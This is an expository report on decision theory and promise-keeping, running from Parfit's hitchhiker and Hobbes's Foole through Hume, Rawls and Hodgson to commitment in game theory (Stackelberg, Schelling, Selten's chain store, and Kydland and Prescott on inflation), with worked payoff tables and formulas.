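# Decision theory, commitment and promises: when the rational act and the successful agent come apart

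## What decision theory asks of an agent, and why promises are hard for it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cares how things turn out but can't be sure how they will. Game theory covers cases where the outcome also depends on the choices of other agents, each trying to anticipate the rest. In both fields, and in much of economics, the main idea of rationality is that at each point of choice, a rational agent picks the available act with the highest expected utility from then on. This report calls that idea standard theory.

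An agent that always follows standard decision theory keeps a promise only when keeping it is the best option at the time, and people who know this won't trust the agent otherwise. Loans, sales on credit, truces and rescues then fall through even when both sides would have benefited. Thomas Hobbes discussed a version of this problem in 1651, and it is still unresolved. Some writers think the theory of rational choice needs changing, while others think it is fine and that rational agents sometimes do badly because of what other people know about them.

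### Utility, dominance and equilibrium

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the case of someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat. She thinks it as likely as not that the boat is seaworthy. A year on a sound boat has utility 200 for her, a year on a leaky one 20, and a year at home 100 whatever the state of the boat. Living on the boat therefore has expected utility 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100, so she should go. In general, for an act A and possible states of the world S₁ to Sₘ,

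$$EU(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p(S_j)\,u(O_j)$$

where p is probability, u is utility and Oⱼ is the outcome of doing A in state Sⱼ.

The agent need not be selfish, since the utilities can reflect any ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, or taking suitable means to one's ends. It lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Promises are not on the list, and they cause trouble without any of those complications, in cases that involve ordinary sums of money and hardly any uncertainty.

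It does need a second person. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes an internet provider who can offer high or low quality, and a customer who can buy or not. High quality costs the provider more, and no contract can verifiably specify it. The provider's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

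Low quality gives the provider more in both columns (3 against 2, and 1 against 0). One option *dominates* another when it does better whatever the other players do, and on standard theory nobody picks a dominated option. The customer has no dominant option. Her *best reply*, the choice that pays her most given what the provider does, is to buy if quality is high and to stay away if it is low. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which everyone's choice is a best reply to everyone else's. This game has just one, low quality and no sale, and it leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 2. (Change the customer's payoff in the top right cell from 1 to 3 and the result is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players have a dominant option and still land on 1 each.)

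When the players move in turn, we can solve the game by *backward induction*, which means working out what the last mover will do, taking that as given, and then stepping back to the move before. If the provider goes first and the customer can see the quality on offer, she will buy high quality and refuse low. The provider is therefore choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1, and picks high. If the customer goes first, the provider will supply low quality whatever she does. Buying would get her 0 and not buying gets her 1, so she does not buy. Promises matter most in games of this second kind, where one side hands something over and the other then decides whether to give anything back.

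Backward induction always yields a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which the players' strategies are best replies in every part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. The lecture notes *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* describe the idea behind it as sequential rationality, or optimal behaviour from any point in the game onward, which is standard theory restated in terms of games.

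*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) reviews a long dispute over Robert Aumann's 1995 theorem that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. The reasoning assumes this common knowledge even at points in the game that rational players who had it would never reach. This worry is serious in long games but has little force in a game of two moves, because the last mover can work out the best act without judging whether the first mover was rational.

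### The hitchhiker

Most later writers use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival because he has no money with him. But he is transparent, so a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows he would not pay once home, because he would gain nothing by it. The driver can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

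In later versions, the traveller faces death rather than an uncomfortable night. The entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, takes the dying traveller from a post called "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve". In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), being left to die is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, the price of the ride is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. This report sets death at 0, treats dollars as utility, and assumes that a purely self-interested driver loses 100 in time and petrol by making the trip.

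| Outcome | Traveller | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driver leaves the traveller behind | 0 | 0 |
| Driver gives the lift, traveller pays | 999,000 | 900 |
| Driver gives the lift, traveller does not pay | 1,000,000 | −100 |

Once the traveller is safe in town, nothing that happens at the cash machine can undo the rescue. Paying leaves the traveller with 999,000 and not paying with 1,000,000, so on standard theory the traveller should not pay. The two main versions of the theory, causal and evidential decision theory, agree on this. The traveller can work this out in advance at the roadside, and so cannot honestly answer yes when the driver asks about the money. The driver sees that a yes would be false, compares −100 for a rescue without payment with 0 for leaving, and drives off. Both get 0, although a rescue followed by payment would have given the traveller 999,000 and the driver 900.

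Nobody in this story miscalculates or suffers from weakness of will. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online reference entry on Arbital, points out that the driver need only be a fairly good judge of faces, not a perfect one, provided the traveller values the resulting increase in the chance of survival at more than $1,000.

Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide in the desert to pay, even though that decision would be worth nearly a million: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." Someone who could make that decision would have to expect to act against their own interest in town, so they would not be the traveller in the example.

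A more natural reaction is that decent people pay, because they would feel wretched otherwise or because they worry about their reputation. These motives can go into the utilities, and the problem then disappears for anyone who minds breaking a promise by more than 1,000. But this changes the example without answering it. If theorists can add a new ingredient to the outcomes in every awkward case, standard theory no longer rules anything out, a danger Thoma notes for fine-grained descriptions of outcomes generally. The useful case to examine is one where breaking the promise still comes out ahead after the utilities include everything the agent cares about.

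The same problem arises in ordinary trade. In an example from Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, a buyer wants a painting for $100 but cannot get the cash until tomorrow. Today is the seller's last day in the country before moving somewhere remote, and suing over $100 from there would cost too much. So the buyer promises to transfer the money tomorrow. By then the buyer will either have the painting already or have no painting to pay for, and either way will have no reason to send the money. A seller who foresees this will keep the painting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats government-backed currency, credit cards and consumer protection law as partial remedies for this kind of distrust between buyers and sellers, and says commerce would be crippled without such remedies.

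### Promises, intentions, plans, dispositions and precommitments

With those remedies, an agent who wants to settle a later act in advance can remove the other options, change the payoffs, or change the one who will be choosing. Any of these is a *commitment*. Other people's beliefs about the later act also matter, since the driver acts on such a belief.

A *promise* is a statement to someone else that one will do something, meant for the other person to rely on. By itself, it doesn't change the speaker's options or material payoffs. It can directly change only the hearer's beliefs, and it may not change those if the hearer knows how the speaker makes choices. People often strengthen promises by agreeing on compensation for a breach, which does change the payoffs. *Words are not Wind* (2023) distinguishes plain promises from those backed by compensation, and notes that whoever breaks the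 agreement will also be reluctant to pay the compensation, so someone has to enforce it.

*Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) models the role of enforcement in contracts. Once one party has accepted the contract, the other's payoff is the larger of what she gets by honouring it and what she gets by reneging. Reneging voids the contract's terms, so they affect only the payoff from honouring it. The law's remedies determine the payoff from reneging. For the traveller in town, honouring costs 1,000 and reneging costs nothing. If a court could be relied on to take 2,000 from defaulters, the traveller would pay, the driver would know it, and the lift would go ahead without any change to standard theory.

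An *intention* is the state of mind of having settled on doing something. The traveller has an excellent reason to intend to pay, because a driver who saw the intention would stop, but this is not a reason to pay. Verbeek describes two ways of dealing with this mismatch. On the first, which he calls the primacy of action, one should intend only what one has independent reason to do, so the benefits of having the intention don't count. On the second, the primacy of intention, the reasons for forming an intention also determine whether carrying it out is rational. Standard theory supports the first view, since it gives past decisions no weight of their own.

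A *plan* lays out a course of action over time. Game theorists call a plan a "strategy" if it specifies a choice for every point at which the player might have to move. "Get the lift, then pay" is a good plan, but making it doesn't change the options in town or the payoffs, so it binds only a planner who sticks to plans.

Sticking to plans, like keeping one's word, is a *disposition*, a person's standing tendency to choose in a certain way. A trustworthy traveller faces the same options and payoffs in town as anyone else but responds to them differently, and a driver who can recognise such a person has good reason to believe the promise. Parfit thinks people can change their dispositions slowly, by forming habits, changing jobs or reading certain books. Verbeek is less sure that people can choose their dispositions, and asks whether they can decide how they will make decisions.

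A *precommitment* uses an outside device, put in place before the moment of choice, to keep the agent to a plan. Verbeek's stock case is Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens without steering towards their song. Tying himself to the mast removes an option. A large side-bet with his companions would change the payoffs, and hypnosis would change Ulysses himself. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that travellers who reason in the standard way would do better if they could bind themselves like this before the driver makes up her mind, but often they cannot, or can do so only at some loss. Verbeek also points out that if the device is another person with authority to interfere later, we again need to explain why that person would act as agreed.

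### Two questions about rationality

Whether the traveller should pay depends on which of two questions one is asking. The *act question* is which act is rational now. Under standard theory, a traveller already in town should keep the money. The *procedure question* is which way of deciding an agent does best to have. For someone who may one day need a lift from a perceptive driver, a way of deciding that leads to paying seems better.

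Parfit accepts both answers. He is examining the self-interest theory, on which the one supremely rational aim is that one's own life go as well as possible, and he distinguishes two ways in which following it might backfire. A thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it, and is often wrong, does badly because he is incompetent, which is no fault in the theory. The hitchhiker makes no mistakes but still does badly because of the kind of person he is. Parfit concludes that even then the theory does not fail on its own terms, because it does not imply that people should remain never self-denying. If they would do better as trustworthy people, it implies that they should become trustworthy if they can. It also implies that, once they have, they act irrationally each time they keep a promise to their own disadvantage.

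A motive can be rational to acquire, and irrational to get rid of, even if the acts it leads to are not rational. In Parfit's example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. The example refutes the general inference from the rationality of a motive to the rationality of the acts it produces. It is less clear that it settles the case of promises, since the drugged man has lost the power to reason, while a traveller who pays as promised can calmly explain why.

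Parfit has a further argument specifically about promises. Suppose the self-interest theory implies that we should get ourselves to believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for us. That belief is false if the theory is true, and if the theory is false, its support for the belief counts for nothing, so the usefulness of the belief is no evidence for it either way. We therefore cannot show from standard theory alone that keeping such promises is rational. Standard theory may still be mistaken, and Parfit allows that we may be right to think that keeping them is rational.

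The same two questions make it ambiguous to call decision theory a normative guide. It can be a standard for judging acts, advice to someone deliberating, or a specification for building an agent. Thoma separates the first two and notes that a theory might be a good standard but poor advice, for instance if most people are bad at estimating expected utility and do better with rules of thumb. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one of their formulas can serve as a constraint, as advice, or as an algorithm for a machine to run. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, likewise treats decision theories as prescriptions for constructing a decision algorithm. Someone who judges the act in town by standard theory will say that the traveller was right not to pay, but can still agree that anyone designing a traveller to send into the desert has good reason to build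 one that pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the correct theory of choice should endorse its own use, and that causal decision theory fails this test because an agent who follows it and can rewrite itself would stop using it for future problems of this kind. Some defenders of causal decision theory accept that consequence and see nothing wrong with it. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of choice endorses, so that settling which procedure is rational also settles which act is rational.

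## Hobbes, Hume and the utilitarians on keeping promises, 1651–1972

The argument for taking the lift and keeping the money is much older than Parfit's example. Hobbes sets out a version of it in *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of strong government, and tries to refute it. Chapter 15 ("Of Other Laws of Nature" in the Standard Ebooks edition) is about covenants, agreements where at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it in the meantime.

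### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes's opponent is a fool who "hath said in his heart, there is no such thing as justice". (Writers usually keep the old spelling and call him the Foole.) Springborg (2010) points out in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that the line paraphrases a Psalm in which the fool denies that there is a God. Hobbes's Foole denies that too, so fear of divine punishment does not hold him back. He grants that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. He asks whether injustice might sometimes agree with reason, given that it is rational for each of us to pursue our own good. His best case is a prize, such as a throne, so large that the winner need not care what anyone else thinks or does. Hobbes gives him an example from English law, under which the crown still passes to an heir convicted of treason and the conviction lapses at that moment.

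Hobbes holds that a promise does not bind when neither side has performed and nobody can enforce the bargain, because each has reason to fear that the other will default. That leaves two cases. In one, a government can compel performance by threatening a punishment greater than the gain from breach, which changes the payoffs much as a reliable court would for the hitchhiker. In the other, the first party has already performed, as the driver has once the hitchhiker is in town.

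Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a breach that happens to turn out well may still have been foolish. He adds that without a government, nobody can stay alive by strength or wit alone. Everyone needs allies, and allies will not take in a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Whoever breaks a covenant "consequently declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so". If others accept him anyway, they are making a mistake, and he cannot reasonably stake his life on their mistakes. Hobbes also argues that those who rebel to gain a throne should expect to fail, and that one who succeeds teaches others to do the same.

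Hobbes's reply to the Foole fits standard decision theory, since it says that the Foole has overlooked what he would lose if exposed. If a breach gains G, exposure loses L and the chance of exposure is p, then breaking the covenant is worthwhile only when G > pL. For someone who depends on allies to stay alive, L is enormous. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, any chance of exposure above 1% makes keeping the covenant the better choice. That covers many ordinary breaches, but the argument weakens as p falls and fails at p = 0, because others learn nothing from a breach they never discover. Hobbes could answer that people are never entitled to feel sure of secrecy. This is often good advice, but it is a claim about the odds, and sometimes the odds are clear, for instance when the only other witness has died.

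One can also read Hobbes's reply as being about the Foole's character more than any single act. The Foole denies justice in his heart and "sometimes also with his tongue". If he announces his principle, or cannot hide it, he loses his allies before he has broken any promise, as the transparent hitchhiker loses his ride. On this reading, the reply bears on the procedure question because it gives the Foole a reason to change how he decides. David Gauthier later built his own answer to the Foole on this idea. But Hobbes's reply still gives a Foole who stays quiet no reason to keep a promise he can safely break.

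Hobbes distinguishes just people from just acts. A just man takes all the care he can to act justly, and he remains just despite an occasional lapse. An unjust man who behaves well out of fear remains unjust, because he is guided by apparent benefit. By that standard, a Foole who accepted Hobbes's argument would keep his covenants but still be unjust. The motive that would hold even when a breach would go undetected is scorn for owing one's comfort to fraud, and Hobbes calls this scorn "rarely found".

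### Hume's farmers

David Hume makes the loss of trust part of what a promise is. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he first asks what goes on in the mind of someone who promises. He rules out a mere resolution, since we can resolve to do something without owing it to anyone, and a desire, since we can bind ourselves to do things we openly dislike. He also rules out willing the act itself, because it lies in the future and the will affects only present actions. That leaves willing the obligation, which Hume thinks absurd because obligations depend on feelings of approval and disapproval that we cannot change at will. He concludes that promises are a human invention and looks for the need they meet.

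People need promises when the two sides of an exchange cannot perform at the same time. Hume imagines two farmers with no affection for each other, one of whom reasons, "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow." Each would gain if they worked on both harvests together. Suppose the helper loses 1 from a day's work and the person helped gains 3, so that an exchange leaves both with 2. Once your corn is in, you would lose 1 by helping me and gain nothing. I foresee this and stay at home, you treat me the same way, and we both lose our harvests. This reasoning is backward induction, which game theorists formalized two centuries later.

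Hume thinks people will stay selfish but can learn to serve their interests less directly. I help you because I foresee that you will return the favour in order to keep such exchanges going, with me or with others. People then adopt a form of words for these exchanges. Whoever says "I promise" expresses a resolution and also accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. He can still break his word, but under the convention doing so puts his future dealings at risk. If you refuse to help me this year, you save 1 and lose the 2 you would have made from each later exchange. According to Hume, the convention can start without a central authority, as long as people have an interest in it and show one another that they do.

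Hume's theory accounts for some odd features of promising. A man who makes a promise while secretly intending to break it is still bound, which makes sense if the point is to let others rely on what they hear. Hume also compares a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee with a man who promises money to a robber. The wounded man is in much the same position as the hitchhiker. Both men promise under pressure, and Hume sees no great difference between them apart from the public interest. He thinks we hold the first man to his word and release the second because society gains from paid rescues and not from robbery.

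But the penalty does not affect someone who will never need to be trusted again. A farmer who is selling up after this harvest saves 1 by staying at home and loses nothing. If both farmers know in advance which harvest will be the last, cooperation can fail in earlier years too. Neither will help in the final year whatever has happened before, so helping the year before earns no reward, and so on back to the first year. Later formal models of reputation show when trust can survive this. Secrecy causes a similar problem at any date, since people who never learn of a breach cannot respond by withdrawing their trust.

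Hume also writes that interest is the first obligation to keep promises, and that a moral sentiment joins it afterwards, arising from public interest, education and the efforts of politicians. Someone brought up this way may well keep a secret promise. This explains why people feel bound even when they would escape the penalty for defaulting. It doesn't show that a person without the feeling makes a mistake by defaulting, or that someone who could lose the feeling would be better off keeping it.

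### Rawls on practices and acts

Hobbes and Hume both write about people who mostly look after themselves, but a similar difficulty with promises arises for act-utilitarianism, which gives everyone's good equal weight. Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no available alternative would have better consequences overall. It has the same form as standard theory, with the general good in place of the agent's own ends.

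Critics sometimes say that utilitarians defend keeping promises by arguing that every broken promise damages the valuable practice of promising, so breaking one is hardly ever for the best. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, reports three objections to this defence by the philosopher W. D. Ross. First, some other good could outweigh the value of the practice. Second, one breach probably does the practice little harm. Third, a son may promise his dying father, with nobody else present, to handle the estate in a certain way. Breaking this promise can't damage the practice, because nobody will know, but the son seems just as bound as if he had promised in public.

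Rawls thinks both sides have overlooked the difference between justifying a practice and justifying an act that falls under it. A practice, in his sense, is an activity whose rules define roles, moves, penalties and permitted defences, as the rules of baseball do. A legislator may argue for a criminal law by its effects on society, while a judge applying it asks only whether the accused broke it. In the same way, we may defend promising by its good consequences, but someone who has made a promise may not appeal to consequences in general when deciding whether to keep it. The point of promising is to give up that freedom so that people can plan ahead. The practice still allows some excuses, including that keeping the promise would have been extremely harmful. But Rawls thinks a person who explained a breach merely by saying that it was best on the whole would show that he did not understand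 what promising is.

He also explains that people miss this because they hold what he calls the summary view of rules, on which a rule only summarizes what people decided in past cases when they judged each one by its consequences. If "keep your promises" were a rule of that kind, anyone with a better estimate of the consequences in a particular case could reasonably set it aside.

Rawls's account partly answers Ross, because the son's obligation no longer depends on how breaking his promise would affect the practice. Rawls presents it as an account of our moral judgments, and taken that way, I don't think secrecy is a problem for it.

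The act question is harder for Rawls. Nobody will ever ask the son for a defence, so it makes no practical difference to him which defences the practice allows. A player who cheats unseen breaks the rules of the game, but it takes a further argument to show that he acts irrationally. Rawls gives an excellent reason to have the practice and to bring people up in it, but he doesn't explain why a thoroughgoing maximizer would abide by it in a case like the son's.

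### Hodgson's argument

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that people who always chose the best act, and knew this about one another, could not make useful promises. Piper's *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (1978) quotes the central passage, which runs roughly as follows.

1. An act-utilitarian does what she promised only if it has the best consequences when the time comes.
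2. Having promised can make those consequences better only if the other person now expects the act more than he otherwise would, and so relies on it.
3. He has good reason to expect it more only if she believes that the promise has made the act more useful.
4. She will believe this only if she thinks that he expects it more. He knows this, and she knows that he does.
5. Neither of them has a starting point. The promise gives him no reason to expect the act, and so gives her no new reason to do it.

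Hodgson makes the same argument about telling the truth. Nobody in the society he imagines is tempted to cheat, so the difficulty is different from the Foole's. In an example from Allan Gibbard's 1971 dissertation, which Piper discusses, two act-utilitarians have agreed to play tennis, and each will go to the courts only if the other is likely enough to come. Both would be glad to play, but neither has a reason to expect the other to come.

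Even if Hodgson is right, act-utilitarianism may still be true. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* (2009) points out that his argument would show only that people should not always live by the theory. Parfit makes the same point about self-interest.

### The replies of Singer and Lewis

Peter Singer replied in 1972 that act-utilitarians would lack the usual motives for lying and breaking promises, such as selfishness and pride. Piper answers that benevolence can also motivate deception, and that having no reason to lie is not a reason to tell the truth. Singer also argued that if a stranger asks which bus to take, the truth is more likely to help than a lie, even if the stranger is as likely to disbelieve it as to believe it, because there is one true answer and there are many false ones. But this advantage disappears when a question has only two possible answers, as in the MIT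 notes' example of whether a late train leaves the city on Monday evenings.

Singer proposed that "I promise to come" could be a truthful report that the speaker intends to come and strongly expects to. The listener can then plan around it, and will be worse off if the speaker doesn't come. But this gives the listener only a forecast, which the speaker will revise if something better turns up. Singer also suggested that act-utilitarians would keep promises in order to support a useful practice. Hodgson had already argued that people who formed a habit of keeping promises would have to stop applying their principle to the acts the habit covered, and so would partly give up the principle.

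In "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (also 1972), David Lewis objected, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, that Hodgson tacitly allows his utilitarians no premises except those in his description of the case. In Lewis's example, two of these utilitarians are in separate rooms, each with a red and a green button, and the best outcome results only if both press the same colour. One tells the other that she has pressed red. Lewis adds the premise, consistent with everything Hodgson said about them, that they tell the truth whenever it is best for the other to have true beliefs. The listener then believes her and presses red, which makes telling the truth the best thing she could have done.

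Rationality and goodwill are consistent with three patterns of behaviour and don't determine which one occurs. If the listener thinks the message is more likely true than false, he follows it, and she does best to be truthful. If he thinks it is more likely false, he presses the opposite colour, and she does best to lie, with equally good results. If he ignores messages, it makes no difference what she sends.

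Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, distinguishes whether everyone's following act-utilitarianism *ensures* the best result for the group from whether it is only *compatible* with that result. Lewis establishes compatibility by showing that act-utilitarians could believe one another's promises, which is enough to defeat the claim that promises among them must fail. To show that they will believe one another, he would need some fact about them beyond their being rational and benevolent.

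Gibbard appeals to a known history of keeping agreements. Piper thinks that he and Lewis both beg the question, because Hodgson is asking how such a history could begin. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she considers Rawls's suggestion that the habits might carry over from an earlier, non-utilitarian society, and asks how the members could publicly adopt them if doing so already requires an agreement. Her demand that utilitarian reasoning alone supply everything seems too strict as a test of whether real people could trust one another. Converts to utilitarianism would already share a language and long experience of people mostly meaning what they say. Where nobody is tempted to do otherwise, a slight inclination to believe one another is enough, though Piper is right that this inclination comes from outside the theory.

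It also works only for some promises. When the tennis players set out, each still depends on the other's turning up, so the expectation still affects which act is best. In the hitchhiker's case, the driver has already acted on the expectation of payment by the time they reach town. An act-utilitarian driver would have stopped without any promise, but a selfish one wants to know whether the traveller will pay. An act-utilitarian traveller will hand over the $1,000 only if the money does more good with the driver than anywhere else, counting the driver's disappointment and any effect on later rescues. The dying father is in an even weaker position, because he will not be alive to be disappointed. If he knows that his son reasons this way, he can learn from the promise at most what the son currently thinks would be best to do with the estate.

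## Commitment in game theory, 1934–1997

Economists approached the subject by asking what an agent gains when everyone can see that its later act is already fixed. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg showed that a firm can earn more by fixing its output before its rival chooses, even though it can no longer adjust.

### Stackelberg's leader and Schelling's devices

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose their output at the same time, then in the only equilibrium each firm produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot outcome. If one firm, the leader, instead puts 6 units on the market before the other decides, the follower's best reply is to produce 3, which brings the price down to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

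Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would earn the most, 20.25, by cutting its output to 4.5. But if the leader could still cut back, the follower would expect it to and would produce more than 3. So the leader earns 18 only because it can't cut back later, when it would want to.

Moving first is a disadvantage in a game like matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whoever shows a coin first loses. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove that a leader who can commit to choosing at random, in proportions the follower knows, always does at least as well as when both players move at once.

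Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) extended the idea from markets to bargaining, crime and nuclear war. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with the view that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who hoped to frighten it away has to expect a battle. A buyer who might give in during a negotiation can leave the choice to an agent who has no authority to go above a certain price, which doesn't require any change in the buyer's preferences.

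Schelling applied the same analysis to threats, which declare a conditional act that would harm the other party, and to assurances, which declare one that would benefit it. In both cases the speaker will usually prefer not to carry out the act when the time comes. Schelling noted that the speaker has to carry out a threat when it fails and a promise when it succeeds.

One of Schelling's examples is a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something disgraceful, or do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could reveal it if the victim talked. He also remarks that companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody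 would lend to them or sign a contract with them.

Game theorists call a threat or promise *credible* if others have reason to expect that the speaker will carry it out. Schelling's devices all give others such a reason. A private resolution doesn't give them one if the player will reconsider at every step, so it has no place in the analysis.

### Selten's chain store

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, built this restriction into the definition of equilibrium. In a 1965 paper on competition between firms, he introduced subgame perfection, which requires strategies to be best replies even in parts of the game that play never reaches. According to Econlib, Selten later wrote that he had not expected people to cite the paper almost exclusively for that definition. In 1975 he proposed a stricter test, under which strategies must remain best replies when every player has a tiny chance of making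 each possible mistake. Play can then reach any point in the game, so no player can neglect a situation by assuming it will never arise.

His best-known example is a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town one local competitor decides in turn whether to open a shop. If she does, the chain store either shares the market with her or fights a price war. Everyone sees each decision before the next competitor chooses. The payoffs in each town are:

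| | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain store fights | 0 | 0 |

With only one town, this game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the competitor enters and the chain store shares. In the other, the chain store plans to fight and the competitor stays out. Planning to fight is a best reply because the plan doesn't affect the chain store's payoff as long as the competitor stays out. But if she did enter, fighting would earn the chain store 0 and sharing would earn it 2, so the second equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

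Backward induction starts with the last of the 20 towns, where there is nobody left to scare, so the chain store will share and the competitor will enter. Nothing that happens in the nineteenth town can change that, so the chain store will share there too, and the same goes for every town back to the first. All 20 competitors enter and the chain store earns 20 × 2 = 40. Yet it seems obvious that the chain store should fight early to scare off later competitors. If it could frighten off the first 17 and then shared with the last three, it would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91.

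Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, described a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning. In the version published in 1978, he admitted that he would fight to deter entry if he were in the chain store's position, and that most people seemed to share this inclination. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote Selten's remark that mathematically trained people see that the induction argument is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

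Selten concluded that people have limited rationality. He suggested that they make decisions by routine, by imagining how things might go and by explicit reasoning, and that they sometimes overrule their reasoning. This may be good psychology, but it is a strange conclusion to draw from the chain store game, because the players with limited rationality stand to earn more than twice as much as those who follow the reasoning.

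The induction may also be poor advice because it relies on too strong an assumption about the competitors. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argues that a player should treat such a game as a one-person decision problem, assigning probabilities to everything the others might do later and then working backward. Fighting in the first town lowers the chain store's payoff by 2, and each later competitor who stays out brings it 3 more than it would get by sharing. With 19 towns to come, fighting is worthwhile if it raises each competitor's chance of staying out by more than 2/57, or about 3.5 percentage points. Someone who fights for this reason is still following standard theory. The induction rules out fighting only on the assumption that the competitors stay certain the chain store will share, even after watching it fight.

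Kaneko and Ishikawa instead question how precisely players can judge payoffs. The usual argument assumes that players can compare any two payoffs exactly and ignore the past. In Kaneko and Ishikawa's theory, players who cannot tell which option is better carry on as before. Players with fine enough judgment still behave as the induction predicts.

So game theory still describes what follows if everybody knows that everybody will reason in a certain way, but it is less reliable as advice to someone who does not know this about the other players. In the last town, however, even a chain store that wants to deter competitors has no reason to fight, because there are none left to deter. The hitchhiker who has already been rescued likewise has nothing left to gain by paying, so Selten's refusal to follow backward induction does not solve the hitchhiker's problem.

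### Governments that would break their own promises

Selten's players have conflicting interests, but Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government can have the same trouble even when it knows exactly what is good for society and wants nothing else. In one of the paper's examples, a government would like nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but if houses were there, it would be right to protect them with dams and levees. People who know this build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Patents are similar. Once something has been invented, it is efficient to let everybody use it freely, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

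In a simple version with two periods, let a₁ and a₂ be the government's policies, y₁ and y₂ the public's decisions, and S the good of society, which depends on all four. The public chooses y₁ first, while trying to foresee a₂. The best plan chooses a₂ so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial y_2}\frac{\partial y_2}{\partial a_2}+\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial a_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial y_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial y_2}\frac{\partial y_2}{\partial y_1}\right]=0$$

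The last term is the effect of the public's expectation of a₂ on its first decision, y₁. A government that chooses a₂ afresh in the second period leaves this term out, because the public has already chosen y₁. In the hitchhiker's case, y₁ is the driver's decision to stop and a₂ is the payment.

Kydland and Prescott's main application is inflation. Write π for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation that people expect when they agree on wages and prices, and u for unemployment, both in per cent. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment for a time. With illustrative numbers, and a loss L that the government wants to keep small,

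$$u = 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi^e - \pi)$$

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2 + 8u$$

Once people have fixed their expectations, an extra point of inflation cuts unemployment by half a point, a benefit of 4. A government gains by raising inflation until the marginal loss from inflation, which equals π, also reaches 4. A government with discretion therefore chooses 4% inflation whatever people expect.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
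|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government commits to zero | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Government surprises the public | 0 | 4 | 3 | 32 |
| Government has discretion and the public knows it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 48 |

Surprise inflation would be best, but the public understands the government's position and expects 4%. The country ends up with 4% inflation, and unemployment is no lower. Promising zero inflation does not help, because if people believed the promise, the government would gain 8 by breaking it.

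Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when each policymaker takes the whole future into account, because nothing makes a later policymaker consider how people's expectations of the later policy influenced their earlier decisions. It also arises without any change in tastes, unlike the problem of shifting preferences that Robert Strotz described in 1955. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society where all households are identical. Discretion can do worse than a rule because people respond to the government's freedom as well as to its policy. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, this seemed impossible before 1977, because a government with discretion could always adopt whatever policy the rule would have required.

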